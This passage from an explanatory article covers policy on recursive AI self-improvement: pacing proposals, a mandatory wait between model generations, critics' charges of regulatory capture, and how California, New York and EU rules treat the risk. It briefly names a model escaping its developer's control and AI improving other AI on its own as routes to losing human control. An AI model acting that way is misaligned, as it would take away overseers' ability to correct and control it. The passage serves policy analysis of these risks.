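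Others want researchers to work on self-improvement openly. A workshop on the subject was planned for a leading AI conference in April 2026. Its organisers thought the field was at an early stage and wanted to encourage many approaches. They welcomed safety research but gave it little space in their proposal. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, called this unconscionable. Open work lets outsiders study methods that companies might otherwise develop in secret, but it also makes those methods available to everyone.

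In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. Such tools would matter even to someone who opposes a slowdown today, because a country is unlikely to keep an agreement to slow down if it can't tell whether others are keeping it.

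In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on the risks to keep up. In November he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Anthropic's own wait is much shorter, at 14 days.

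A fixed wait between generations has little effect on slow progress but greatly slows runaway self-improvement. If generations come six months apart, a 14-day wait adds at most 8% to each interval. But however fast the AI worked, a 14-day wait would limit it to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. Developers might get round the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a much stronger model, and the old model could keep working during the wait.

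Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this asks for too little. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Both men worry about China, but they disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to align a superintelligent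 AI. If it takes a year or two, a domestic slowdown might be enough.

Critics question Amodei's motives on two grounds. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially with the leading company guiding it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company's use of regulation to hold back its rivals. He had accused Anthropic of this before, and the company rejects the charge. Mandatory testing would fit the charge in one respect, since it would cost small developers proportionately more. The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would mostly restrict the leaders and give others time to catch up.

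### What the law covers

None of the main laws on frontier AI sets a limit on self-improvement.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. The law counts a model's escape from its developer's control as one of these risks, but has no separate provision for AI that improves itself or speeds up research. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and comes into force in January 2027.

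The European Union's code of practice comes closest to setting a limit on self-improvement. It lists self-improvement, and AI that creates or improves other AI on its own, as possible causes of a loss of human control. Developers who sign the code must assess that risk and keep it at a level they themselves define as acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act, the law behind the code, also applies to developers who don't sign.

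GovAI points out that these laws grew partly out of the companies' own policies. The laws mostly require developers to write rules and follow them. A Californian developer can be fined for breaking its published plan, but it can change the plan if it explains why. Anthropic handles these legal duties in separate documents, so crossing the threshold in its policy had no automatic legal effect.

Most of these rules would not apply to the software-repairing agent. Its 1,000 copies would take in $48 million a year, while California's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The agent also has no company policy to follow. The scientists wrote the Beijing red line for any AI system, so it would cover this agent, but no government has made it law.
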